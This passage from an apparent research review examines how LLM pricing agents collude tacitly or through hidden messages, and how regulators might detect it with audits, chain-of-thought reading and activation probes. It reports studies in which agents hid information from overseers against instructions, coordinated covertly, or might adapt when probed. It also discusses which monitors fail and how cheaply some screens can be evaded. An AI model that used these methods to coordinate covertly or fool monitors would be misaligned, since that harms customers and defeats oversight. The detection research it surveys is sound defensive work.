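Sharing a model doesn't guarantee high prices either. Half of the markets with only DeepSeek ended close to the competitive price, and prices also fell in a small test by the consultancy Keystone. The test, reported in *Policing an Invisible Handshake* by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues, paired OpenAI's GPT-4o with itself and o3-mini with itself in the test market, using the profit prompt from Fish and colleagues. Each pair ran eight times, for 3,000 rounds each time, ten times as long as in the original experiment. Prices started high and then fell. The o3-mini agents reached the competitive price within 500 to 700 rounds. The GPT-4o agents took longer and sometimes hadn't reached it by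 the end.

Bagaria and colleagues suggest that more advanced models are less likely to keep prices high. GPT-5.2, a much newer reasoning model, is evidence against this because it charged supracompetitive prices with the same prompt. But Fish and colleagues measured those prices over rounds 251 to 300, when Keystone's o3-mini agents hadn't reached the competitive price either. Both results could be right if high prices fall over time.

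Few of the other experiments ran long enough to test Keystone's result. Keppo and colleagues' patient pairs stopped after 195 rounds on average, because the researchers ended each run once prices had stayed close together for 100 rounds. The markets with four providers' models lasted 200 rounds. Even if Keystone's result holds more widely, customers may wait a long time for prices to fall. For a firm that changes its prices once a day, 500 to 700 rounds would take about one and a half to two years.

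## Telling tacit collusion from competition

Agents that collude tacitly send no messages, so an investigator has to work from their prices, their software or their written reasoning. All of these can look much the same in a competitive market. The available tests differ mainly in how much knowledge of the market and access to the agents they require.

### Comparing prices with a benchmark

The most direct test compares the sellers' price with the competitive price. This is easy in the test market because the researchers chose the costs and the demand formula. In a real market, an investigator would have to estimate both.

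Suppose two sellers both charge 1.925. This is the monopoly price if each unit costs them 1, but the competitive price if each unit costs them 1.53. Both figures assume a differentiation parameter of 0.25. If it were 0.60, so that fewer customers switched to a cheaper product, 1.925 would be the competitive price even at a cost of 1.

Sellers know their costs better than anyone else, and a colluding firm has a reason to overstate them. Some costs are also hard to define. The cost of selling one more airline seat, for example, depends on whether another passenger would have bought it later.

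Even a correct benchmark does not show why a price is high. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, markets with four GPT agents had the highest average price, 2.62. Judged by price alone, these agents would look like the most successful cartel in the experiment, but they earned less than they would have under competition.

### Screens

Investigators use screens to look for suspicious patterns in prices instead of judging their level. Typical signs are prices that move together, hardly respond to costs, or rise suddenly with no visible cause. In auctions, investigators also look for rivals that take turns winning.

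The way prices respond to costs can help distinguish collusion from competition. If the cost of a unit in the test market rises from 1.00 to 1.10, the competitive price rises from 1.473 to 1.563, but the monopoly price rises only from 1.925 to 1.953. Competing sellers would therefore pass on about 90% of the increase, and a perfect cartel less than a third. These figures depend on the demand formula. If a 1% price increase always lost a seller the same percentage of its customers, a monopolist would pass on more than the whole cost increase. Competing sellers may also be slow to pass on costs because they have signed long contracts.

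Prices that move together are ambiguous evidence of collusion. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give the example of hotels in a business district, which all raise their prices during the week because each knows that demand is higher then. The researchers argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices. Agents on the same language model may also set identical prices because they share a habit, such as Gemini's opening price of 3.00.

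A sudden price increase might come from new software that estimates demand better than a manager did. Even a price war followed by a return to high prices, which looks like punishment, can come from ordinary demand estimation, as in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is already screening for algorithmic collusion, according to its post *AI and collusion* (2026). It uses machine learning and AI agents alongside older tools, and treats the results as one piece of evidence among others. The post doesn't name the patterns the CMA looks for. Publishing them would help colluding firms, because an agent could defeat a screen for unusually stable prices by randomly changing its price by a cent or so, at almost no cost.

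### Forcing a price cut

An investigator who can run the agent can test how it responds to a price cut without waiting for a price war. Calvano and colleagues forced one of their trained algorithms to cut its price, and the other retaliated. An authority could run the same test with a copy of a real agent. For an LLM agent, it would need the model, the instructions, the agent's notes and the price history up to the round where the test starts.

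The authority would then run the agent many times from that point, sometimes with the rival's true last price and sometimes with a lower one. It needs many runs because a language model can choose different prices after reading the same text. Some runs should also use a higher rival price, to show whether the agent punishes price cuts or reacts the same way to any change. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso objected that the original test did not distinguish between the two.

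An agent that lowers its price after a rival's cut may be maximising its own profit rather than punishing the rival. If the rival cuts from 1.925 to 1.662 and the agent expects it to stay there, the agent's most profitable price for the next round is about 1.555. A price clearly below 1.555 would be better evidence of punishment, as would a low price that continues after the rival has returned to 1.925. But a price somewhat below 1.555 could also be a small misjudgement, because it barely reduces the agent's profit. Against a rival at 1.662, the agent earns 0.305 by charging 1.555 and 0.297 by charging 1.473.

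Access is another obstacle, because the deployer has the notes and the price history, while the provider controls the model and may have replaced it by the time an authority asks for it. Hartline and colleagues add that real pricing software receives so many kinds of input that nobody could test more than a small fraction of them. They also mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars were programmed to run cleaner during official tests than on the road. An LLM agent might recognise a test without such programming. Lee and Park warn in *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) that agents may adapt their reasoning once they detect a probe.

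A lack of punishment for undercutting doesn't establish that a market is competitive. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Gemini and Claude agents kept prices high even though they responded to only about one in five new undercuts.

### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that measures regret, the profit a seller missed by not using a better pricing rule. The audit needs neither a copy of the agent nor data from its rivals.

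Two sellers that both charge 1.925 earn 0.337 each. Against a rival charging 1.925, a fixed price of about 1.66 would have earned 0.412, so each seller's regret is about 0.074 per round for as long as both keep charging 1.925. Two sellers at 1.473 have no regret, because neither would have earned more at any other price. Regret is a useful sign of collusion because the calculation leaves out how rivals would have reacted. A seller that avoids undercutting only to prevent retaliation therefore has high regret.

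Even a competitive algorithm makes mistakes while it learns, so the audit requires average regret to approach zero as the rounds accumulate. The researchers use a strict version called calibrated regret:

$$R = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t) \right]$$

Here T is the number of rounds, p_t is the price the seller charged in round t, and u_t(p) is the profit it would have earned at price p in that round. The rule σ replaces each price with another, such as 1.66 wherever the seller charged 1.925. A simpler version of regret compares the seller's profit only with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price in every round.

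The simpler version can miss collusion, as an example from Hartline and colleagues shows. One seller has a unit cost of 0.10 and can recognise customers who value both products at no more than 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. It earns about 0.178 per potential customer, slightly more than any single price would have earned, so it passes the simpler version. But it would have earned 0.191 if it had kept the 0.30 price and charged everyone else 0.60. The strict version counts this difference as regret.

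*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which two sellers without such private information hold prices above the competitive level for a substantial share of the rounds, yet both pass the simple test. At such prices, the two sellers can't both pass the strict test.

### What the regret audit needs

The auditor has to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. In the original audit, the agent therefore gives every permitted price at least a small probability in each round and records those probabilities. Suppose it charges 1.66 with 5% probability and sells to 62% of customers whenever it does. The auditor records 0.62/0.05 = 12.4 for that price in those rounds and 0 in the other rounds. Over many rounds, the average is 0.62, the share the seller would have had if it had always charged 1.66.

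The refined audit lets sellers avoid some prices. For an unused price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much as at the next lower price it did use, or to every customer if it never charged a lower one. This gives the highest regret consistent with the data. A seller still has to experiment with prices. One that charged the competitive price of 1.473 in every round would fail, because the auditor would assume it could have sold just as much at 1.90.

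This is a problem for LLM agents, which usually name one price and don't record the probabilities of other prices. Hartline and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from how often the seller charged each price over a period when its pricing changed slowly. That would not help with agents like Gemini and Claude in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, which almost stopped changing their prices after round 30.

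The audit also needs a lot of data. If each of the 15 prices in Calvano and colleagues' experiment has a probability of at least 1%, and the audit is set to fail sellers with a regret of 0.074, the formula in the refined paper guarantees 95% accuracy after about 120 billion rounds. At one price per second, that would take roughly 3,700 years. The formula covers the worst case, and the researchers' own simulations used only a million rounds. They still consider the audit most suitable for online markets with very frequent sales.

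The auditor doesn't need to know the demand formula, but the result depends on which costs the auditor considers plausible. In the simulations, two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 mostly ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. With the correct cost of 0.10, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the researchers' example threshold. If the auditor also considered a cost of 0.30 plausible, the estimate fell to 0.003 and the seller passed. Likewise, the sellers charging 1.925 in the test market would have no regret if their costs were 1.53. The researchers suggest requiring pricing software to log the cost the firm enters, though a firm could enter a false one.

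A seller can also fail the audit because its software is bad at finding profitable prices, as the GPT agents that priced themselves out of the market presumably would. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable, since a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use such software. That may justify requiring the audit by law, but failing it is still weak evidence of collusion.

### High prices without threats

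*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* studies a market in which prices are close to the monopoly level even though neither seller makes threats and one of them would pass the strict regret test. In the simplest version, the two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and every customer buys from the cheaper seller as long as its price is at most 1. The monopoly price is therefore 1, and the competitive price is close to zero.

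One seller uses a learning algorithm whose calibrated regret approaches zero. The other ignores its rival and draws its price from the same fixed distribution every round. For example, its probability of charging at least x could be 0.37/x, for any x between 0.37 and 1. The learning seller then earns about 0.37 per round at any price in this range, because a higher price wins proportionally fewer customers. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price near 1 the learning seller's best choice.

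The seller with the fixed distribution undercuts that price in about 63% of rounds and also earns an average of 0.37 per round. Customers pay about 0.74 on average, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* also gives numerical evidence for this price level.

The learning seller passes the strict audit because no other price would have earned it more. Its rival fails because it could have charged just under 1 in every round and taken nearly the whole market. Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would therefore catch this rival. But the rival isn't making a mistake, because if it always charged just under 1, the learning seller would start to undercut it. Neither seller would gain much by switching to another algorithm.

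An authority that audited only the learning seller would find nothing wrong, so a regret audit has to cover every seller. A forced price cut would reveal even less, because the seller with the fixed distribution doesn't react to its rival and the learning seller adjusts to whichever prices are profitable.

The seller with the fixed price distribution doesn't have to choose the best one for prices to stay high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* proves that the average price stays at some constant fraction of the monopoly price if this seller's pricing policy earns at least as much as random prices would. But the guaranteed fraction is small, and the model assumes that customers always buy, however high the prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) notes that sellers often use learning algorithms much simpler than those behind modern AI,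 and the example suggests that even simple algorithms could keep prices high.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

An LLM agent's chain of thought gives an investigator evidence that older pricing algorithms didn't provide, but it may be incomplete. Lee and Park cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used hints mentioned them less than 20% of the time.

Lee and Park put nine models into the test market with two sellers and eight of them into a version with three. All sellers in a market ran on the same model, for 300 rounds. The researchers compared the agents' reasoning with their behaviour in two ways:

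- **Causes:** In the two-seller markets, another language model extracted causal claims from the reasoning, such as that the rival's price affects the agent's own. Statistical tests then showed which variables actually predicted which.
- **Intentions:** Keywords marked the reasoning in each round as cooperative, competitive or neutral. The researchers compared these labels with whether the agent charged more or less than its rival's last price.

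The last two columns of the table are for markets with two sellers.

| Model | Profit gain, two sellers | Profit gain, three sellers | Match on causes (1 is perfect) | Gap on intentions (0 is none) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
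| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Of the nine models, GPT-5 described the causes of its prices most accurately, yet it still earned more than the competitive profit. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profit gain and described the causes of its prices poorly, but it was open about its intention to cooperate. Lee and Park found no significant correlation between a model's profit gain and the accuracy of its description. They conclude that monitoring the chain of thought can't be the only safeguard against collusion.

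The experiment shows that accurate reasoning doesn't imply competitive pricing. Lee and Park never asked a person or a model to judge from the reasoning which markets were collusive, so the experiment doesn't show that reading the reasoning fails to detect collusion. Their results suggest that such a reader might have done fairly well. Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could identify coordination between the Claude agents from the reasoning alone. The six open models never used cooperative language, and five of them earned less than the competitive profit.

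The tests for causes detect price changes that predict other price changes, so they find little when prices are stable. In representative runs with three sellers, Sonnet 4.5 settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds, and the tests found only one link between the sellers' prices. GPT-5 went through a price war and a recovery, and the tests found all six possible links. Sonnet's lower score may reflect its stable prices more than any inaccuracy in its reasoning. The measure of intentions has a similar weakness, because it counts two agents that hold the same monopoly price as neutral.

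The profit gains for two sellers are probably too high as well. Lee and Park give competitive and monopoly profits of 0.183 and 0.316, but the demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337. Sonnet 4.5's average profit gain with one of the two prompts was 1.04, which would be impossible with the correct figures. If Lee and Park calculated the profit gains from their stated profits, the correct values would be about 0.79 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Haiku 4.5, and Mistral's would be negative. Their benchmarks for three sellers are nearly right, so GPT-5 remains an example of accurate reasoning with supracompetitive prices.

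The agents' instructions didn't mention that anyone would read their reasoning. An agent that expected an overseer might write less openly, as some of Agrawal and colleagues' sellers did in their messages after a warning. Even completely honest reasoning might not settle the question, because an agent that writes that it wants to avoid a price war could be describing a fear of retaliation or repeating ordinary business advice.

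### Evidence from real markets

Researchers can also compare prices before and after real firms adopt pricing software. In Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, margins rose only where both local rivals had adopted the software.

The petrol study didn't find higher margins when only one seller adopted the software, which makes some alternatives to collusion less likely. If the software just estimated demand better, a single adopter's margin should have risen too. Faster pricing is another possible explanation. Brown and MacKay (2023), as summarised in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, show that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. The slower seller would then act as a price leader, much like a patient agent facing a myopic one, with no need for punishment. But this explanation also predicts higher margins with a single adopter, so the petrol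 study's finding counts against it as well.

Because the petrol stations chose whether to adopt the software, any study of this kind has to rule out other causes, such as a change in local demand, for the higher margins where both stations adopted it.

In a study first released in 2022, with a 2025 version, Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. The CMA cites both studies as evidence supporting concern about algorithmic collusion, but says researchers have reached no overall consensus. Both studies began before LLM agents were available for pricing, so their evidence is about older software.

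### Collusion or poor learning?

Abada and Lambin (2023) suggest instead that prices are high because the algorithms haven't learned how profitable undercutting would be. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* reports that their learning algorithms didn't reach supracompetitive prices at full computational capacity, but could when the researchers limited the algorithms' exploration. The algorithms stored too little information to threaten each other.

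The Q-learning sellers in the refined regret paper reach high prices even though they can't punish a price cut. They keep one profit estimate for each price and no record of their rival's prices. In 1% of rounds, they pick one of 19 prices at random, so they try any particular price this way only about once every 1,900 rounds. By then the rival may have changed its price, so the old estimate may be wrong. Hartline and colleagues attribute the high prices in their simulations to these inaccurate estimates.

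A regret audit can't separate poor learning from collusion, because sellers fail it in both cases. Researchers with access to the algorithms could let them explore more, or give them data on what they would have earned at other prices. Prices should then fall if the algorithms hadn't learned that undercutting was profitable, but change little if they had and were keeping prices high to avoid retaliation. Asker and colleagues found that whether prices end up competitive depends largely on whether an algorithm learns from the profits it would have earned at other prices.

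Another approach is to calculate how much a seller could gain by undercutting, after accounting for its rival's reactions. The evidence on the type of algorithm that Calvano and colleagues used supports both explanations to some extent. Retaliation made nearly all single price cuts unprofitable, but the algorithms missed the better long-run plans that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found.

LLM agents are unlikely to be completely ignorant of how price affects sales, since Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents could predict that a lower price usually sells more. But they may not be able to predict how much more. An agent that settles on a high price early and stops experimenting might never learn the size of the effect.

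An investigator without access to the agents could watch what happens when a new seller enters the market or an existing one changes its software. If the other sellers had only learned poorly, that seller could undercut them and keep the extra profit for some time. If they were colluding by threat of punishment, they should cut their prices soon after being undercut and raise them again once that seller raised its own. The difference between one and two adopters in the petrol study does not separate these explanations, because two algorithms that learn poorly can also keep each other's prices high.

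## Steganographic collusion: agreements hidden in ordinary messages

In 1984, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. They can communicate only by letters, which a warder carries and reads. If the warder sees anything suspicious, he stops delivering the letters, so the prisoners have to hide their plan in text that looks ordinary. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the canonical thought experiment for covert communication.

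In a market, the prisoners are the pricing agents of two rival firms, the escape plan is an agreement on prices, and the warder is the overseer. The comparison is imperfect because two prisoners may have settled on a code before their arrest, whereas separate firms' agents may never have communicated privately. Another difference is that the warder wants to prevent the escape, while a firm that reads its own agent's messages profits if the agreement works.

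Encryption would not help the prisoners, because the warder can see that he can't read an encrypted letter and refuse to carry it. Steganography hides the fact that there is a secret. A marketplace could ban unreadable messages between sellers, but they could still hide an agreement in remarks about demand or delivery dates, which the marketplace could hardly ban without making the channel useless for honest business.

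### How many messages a test needs

Hidden messages are easier to find the more they change the text that carries them. Christian Cachin proposed a measure of this change in 1998, and Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies it to agents of different organisations. The measure compares two probability distributions over possible messages. P describes an agent with nothing to hide, and Q describes one whose messages also carry hidden information. The relative entropy between them is

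$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose there are only two kinds of message and an innocent agent sends each half the time. If an agent hiding information in its messages sends them 56% and 44% of the time, the relative entropy between the two distributions is about 0.01 bits per message. An overseer who reads only a few messages could not reliably detect the difference, but one who reads enough of them could.

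To see how many are enough, suppose that the overseer wants to catch 90% of colluding pairs and raise a false alarm for only 1% of innocent ones. The test turns a pile of messages into a yes or a no, and this step can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart than they already were. The messages must therefore contain a total relative entropy of at least

$$0.01\log_2\frac{0.01}{0.90} + 0.99\log_2\frac{0.99}{0.10} \approx 3.21 \text{ bits}$$

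If the messages are independent, their relative entropies add up. If each message contributes 0.01 bits, the overseer needs at least about 320 messages. After 50 messages, even the best possible test with the same false-alarm rate would catch no more than about a third of colluding pairs. An overseer who sees only a quarter of the messages would have to wait until the agents had exchanged about 1,280.

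Ghanem uses a looser formula, which gives a minimum of about 230 messages for the same example. Both numbers are optimistic because they are calculated as if the overseer knew both distributions exactly. In practice, it would have to estimate P from messages it believes are innocent, and would know little about Q.

If the relative entropy is zero, the two kinds of text are statistically identical, so no test on the messages alone can do better than guessing, however many messages the overseer reads. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) describes existing methods that reach zero in theory. They require the two sides to share a secret key and to control precisely how a model picks its words.

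Ghanem argues that hiding more information per message generally makes the text less like ordinary text. There should therefore be a rate of hidden communication below which no outside test works and above which detection is feasible. Methods that leave the distribution of the text unchanged seem to be an exception, since they can still carry a useful amount of information. With cruder methods, detection depends partly on how much the cartel needs to communicate.

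### Four bits are enough to choose a price

A price agreement needs very little information. Choosing one of 16 prices takes four bits, because four yes-or-no answers can distinguish 16 options. Naming which of four sellers should win the next auction takes two bits. In the test environments that Ghanem proposes, the hidden content is typically one to three bits per round.

A common defence is to have another model reword every message before delivery while keeping its meaning. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Roger and Greenblatt that rewording limited the hiding methods they had built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text under the conditions they studied. At that rate, rewording would stop an agent from secretly sending a customer database, but four bits might still get through in roughly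 220 words, about the length of an ordinary business email.

Rewriting also can't remove information conveyed by an agent's choice of what to say, which would include signals carried by true statements. Motwani and colleagues add that rewriting causes delays and can interfere with honest work if it changes a message's meaning. For example, a marketplace that changed a delivery date or a quantity would cause problems for every seller.

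### What agents of rival firms would have to share

The two agents need a shared convention for writing and reading hidden content before they can exchange any. Motwani and colleagues point out that they must arrive at it without discussing it openly, since the overseer would see the discussion. One organisation can give all its agents the same private instructions. Managers at two rival firms could agree on a code and pass it to their agents, but then the managers have already formed a cartel and the agents only carry its messages. Agents that set up a code in a private chat would leave the chat as evidence.

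Two copies of a model might not need such contact, because they have learned from the same text and could independently choose the same convention. Motwani and colleagues tested this with copies of GPT-4 that could not communicate. The copies chose the same scheme for encoding and decoding about 56% of the time when the scheme was simple, about 16% when it was complex, and about 22% when it was written as program code.

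These rates are high enough to take seriously when rival firms rent the same model. But the researchers asked the copies to come up with a scheme. Two pricing agents would have to do so unprompted, and guess from an ordinary-looking message that the other was using a scheme. The test also doesn't show that models from different providers would make matching choices.

Another weakness for colluders who rely on a convention from shared training is that it isn't secret. If the rival's copy of the model can work out the code, an overseer's copy might too. The most secure methods need a key that outsiders don't have. Shared training doesn't provide one, and seems more likely to supply a simple code that an overseer with the same model has a fair chance of reading.

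Both agents also need a motive. Motwani and colleagues describe the general case, in which agents achieve their goals better by colluding but face a penalty if caught. If nobody can detect hidden collusion, it serves them better than either honest competition or open collusion. In the test market, charging the monopoly price instead of the competitive one earns each firm an extra 0.115 per round. If getting caught costs a firm 1, or nearly nine rounds of that extra profit, colluding for one round is worth the risk when the chance of getting caught is below about 11.5%. Hiding the messages might lower the chance from above that threshold to below it.

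Agents have less motive to hide messages where they can keep prices high without communicating. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents came close to monopoly profits by responding to prices alone, so a hidden channel would have added little profit and a new risk. A hidden channel would be more useful where tacit coordination is difficult, such as among five sellers that can't settle on a common price. But all five would have to understand the same code, and one outsider could spoil the agreement by undercutting them.

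### Hiding on instruction

Motwani and colleagues tested six models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In a test with an overseer, GPT-4 agents coordinated through hidden messages undetected about 26% of the time. GPT-4 applied one elementary cipher correctly in 92% of attempts and another in 54%, but it could not perform modern encryption without a tool for running code. The researchers concluded that the models of the time lacked the abilities needed for advanced steganography, and that monitoring combined with standard security measures would probably contain the risk. They also found that these abilities improved with model size, so the GPT-4 results are weak evidence about current models.

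Rose and colleagues report that Rippin and colleagues showed in 2026 that language models can carry out secure steganography when they have a coding environment and shared resources for coordination. This removes the obstacle that GPT-4 had with encryption, but it does not explain how agents of rival firms would come to share those resources.

Rose and colleagues also built a test in which two agents cheat at blackjack. Before each game, the two negotiate a signalling scheme in a private channel. During the game, one counts cards and signals the count through its table talk, and the other uses the signal to decide how much to bet. The pairs invented a new scheme for each of 20 games. Even strong Claude models that read the table talk could not tell these games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of the kind of scheme. Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 when given examples of collusion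 from a different task.

The blackjack agents were told to cheat and had a private place to prepare, so the test shows what current models can do under favourable conditions. It doesn't show whether they would do the same in a market.

Denamganaï tested whether a seller in a simulated market would follow coded messages, using DeepSeek's v4-flash model. The seller's private instructions explained the code, and a script wrote the messages it received. In a preliminary check, the seller followed the code in 35 of 36 simulated hours of trading. When the messages also stated an intention in plain words, it followed the code in 59 of 90 hours. The rate was 74% when the words agreed with the code and 57% when they contradicted it. The visible meaning of a message can apparently make a pricing agent less likely to follow the hidden one.

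### Hiding that agents learn in training

Mathew and colleagues found in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024) that hidden communication can emerge without anyone asking for it. According to Rose and colleagues, simple forms appeared when the training rewards encouraged them by mistake, and rewriting the messages did not always stop it. Denamganaï reports that, in one result from that work, the receiver still decoded a single hidden bit more than 90% of the time after rewriting. One bit is enough to distinguish between two options, such as raising a price or leaving it alone.

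This is stronger evidence of risk than the instructed tests, because the researchers didn't have to tell the agents to hide anything. But this kind of training develops the sender and receiver together, while rival firms would normally train or configure their agents separately. None of these experiments tested the closest market equivalent, in which two agents both keep learning from their profits while they exchange messages, and an overseer punishes suspicious wording.

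### Hiding that nobody asked for

In another experiment by Motwani and colleagues, a GPT-4 agent that gave investment advice received inside information, along with repeated instructions not to share it. The agent was also told that an overseer was watching its output. It refused to reveal anything until it and the user had some common knowledge that the overseer seemed to lack. It then disguised the information and passed it on, although its instructions still prohibited this. The user wanted the information and the experimenters supplied the common knowledge, so the hiding was only partly spontaneous. The example is also qualitative and doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs.

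*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models for unprompted collusion. Teams of agents worked on tasks such as assigning software jobs or arranging hospital transfers. The researchers gave two members of a team a private channel but no instruction to use it against the others. They measured each agent's regret in task rewards instead of profits. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's.

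| Instructions to the pair | Models in which the pair's advantage rose | Models in which the messages looked clearly more collusive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction to collude | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Told to maximise their joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The second result column is based on scores from GPT-5.4, which the researchers checked against human judgements. They call it hidden collusion when the actions favour the pair but the messages look innocent. On its own, the count of 11 models is weak evidence of hidden collusion. If the channel made no difference, about half the models would show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time, but 15 or more only about 1% of the time.

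Innocent-looking messages in that channel may not have contained a code either. The pair could have coordinated better because it had more opportunity to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

Their measure would also mislead an overseer in a market. A colluding pair in a cooperative team has low regret because it gets the best jobs, but sellers that hold the monopoly price have high regret, as in Hartline and colleagues' audit. A third seller that undercuts them in the most profitable way has no regret. The measure would therefore give the cartel a negative advantage, as if it were the victim.

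Other evidence is hard to classify. Rose and colleagues report that in one environment where agents had no instruction to collude, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. In the other 227, they may have hidden it in their messages, or the collusion may have been tacit.

None of these studies reports hidden messages between agents of real rival firms. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were all OpenAI's, and they used unmonitored channels instead of hiding messages in text that an overseer reads. Successful steganography would look like ordinary business correspondence, so a lack of reports from companies would be only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

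### Reading the model instead of the message

An overseer with access to a model's internals can look for collusion in its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise a property such as deception from these numbers.

Rose and colleagues trained probes for their benchmark, NARCBench, on simulated committees. Four agents discussed a decision and voted, and in half the runs some of them had secretly agreed to push for the worse option. The probe gave each agent a score, and the researchers combined these scores in several ways, such as taking the highest in the group or the gap between the two highest and the two lowest.

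The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run receives a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. On the blackjack games, which the probes had not seen in training, the best probing method reached 0.99 to 1.00 for each of four openly available models. Models that read the table talk had failed to detect the collusion in these games.

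No method was best everywhere, so an overseer that has to choose one in advance might do worse. The test also had only 20 honest games. Even a probe that raised no false alarms in them could still raise one in up to about 14% of honest games overall, which would be far too many for a marketplace with thousands of sellers. When Rose and colleagues tried the probes on agents that had not been told to collude, the results carried over only partly.

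Mohsin and Rahman (2026) explain in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that a probe can score well on NARCBench by recognising the instruction to collude, which every colluder has received and no honest agent has. They added agents that received the same instruction but refused to follow it.

| What the probe had to separate | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Colluders from refusers, using the published NARCBench method | 0.46 |
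| Colluders from refusers, after training on both | 1.00 |
| The same, with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 |
| Agents that freely chose to collude from those that declined, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into them from honest agents, with no instruction | 0.995 |

The published method couldn't tell a colluder from an agent that had refused to collude. The perfect score in the second row came mostly from a note in the refusers' instructions. When the researchers removed the note, the score fell to 0.61. The last two rows suggest that activations contain some information about the decision to collude or refuse, although Mohsin and Rahman warn that the last result may partly reflect other traces of the training.

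The share of cases a probe catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate is more useful to an overseer. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe trained on free choices caught 45% of collusion attempts. A reader that had every agent's public position in every round caught only 5%, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had argued for the target in public before the vote. A rule based only on the votes reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it detected nothing before the vote, when an overseer could still have prevented the outcome.

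The findings matter for pricing because if two agents reached a hidden agreement on their own, there would be no instruction for the probe to detect. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a rival or a marketplace usually couldn't use this method anyway.

### Comparing messages with later prices

A hidden price agreement harms customers only if somebody acts on it. A message may look normal and the resulting price may be plausible, yet the two can be connected in a way they wouldn't be between honest competitors. Cachin's measure leaves out this connection because it covers only the messages. Comparing the messages with prices may therefore show that one agent is following another, even if the messages alone show no sign of it.

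Suppose firm A's agent has sent 100 messages with roughly the same meaning, 50 in one wording and 50 in another. If firm B raises its price after 45 of the first group and only 5 of the second, the meaning of the messages can't explain the difference. The comparison has to separate wording from meaning because honest competitors also react to each other's news, for example by raising prices after a message about rising costs.

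Ghanem proposes a detector that suits rival firms because it needs no access to their models. It estimates how strongly an agent's messages predict outcomes such as the winner of an auction, and checks whether the connection disappears when the agents' identities are shuffled. It also looks for unusual language, timing and use of tools. To limit false alarms, it sets its threshold using runs without collusion. Ghanem labels all the accuracy figures in the paper as placeholders for measurements not yet made, so the detector's accuracy is unknown.

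The people running such a detector don't know in advance which differences in wording matter. If the detector checks 1,000 differences and each has a 1% chance of looking suspicious by accident, about ten innocent ones will. It also needs repeated examples, because one message followed by one price increase could be a coincidence.

Denamganaï avoids this search by testing whether a seller's agent responds to the wording of a rival's message. The test takes the text that the agent received before it set a price, rewords the rival's message without changing its meaning, and runs the agent again. It then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that has the seller's role and the public history but none of the agent's private instructions or notes. Both should respond to the message's meaning. If only the seller's agent responds to the wording, it must have information that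 the outsider lacks.

The size of a response is the total variation distance between the agent's choices before and after rewording, which runs from 0 to 1. For example, if an agent keeps its price 90% of the time after the original message and 30% after the reworded one, and otherwise lowers it, the distance is 0.6. The test result is the seller's distance minus the outsider's, corrected for random variation.

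Denamganaï tried this in a version of Agrawal and colleagues' auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each condition had ten markets, except that the last two rows below come from the same ten. The table also shows how many markets Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as collusive after reading all the sellers' messages.

| Condition | Seller's response minus outsider's (95% interval) | Markets flagged from messages |
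| --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction to collude | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
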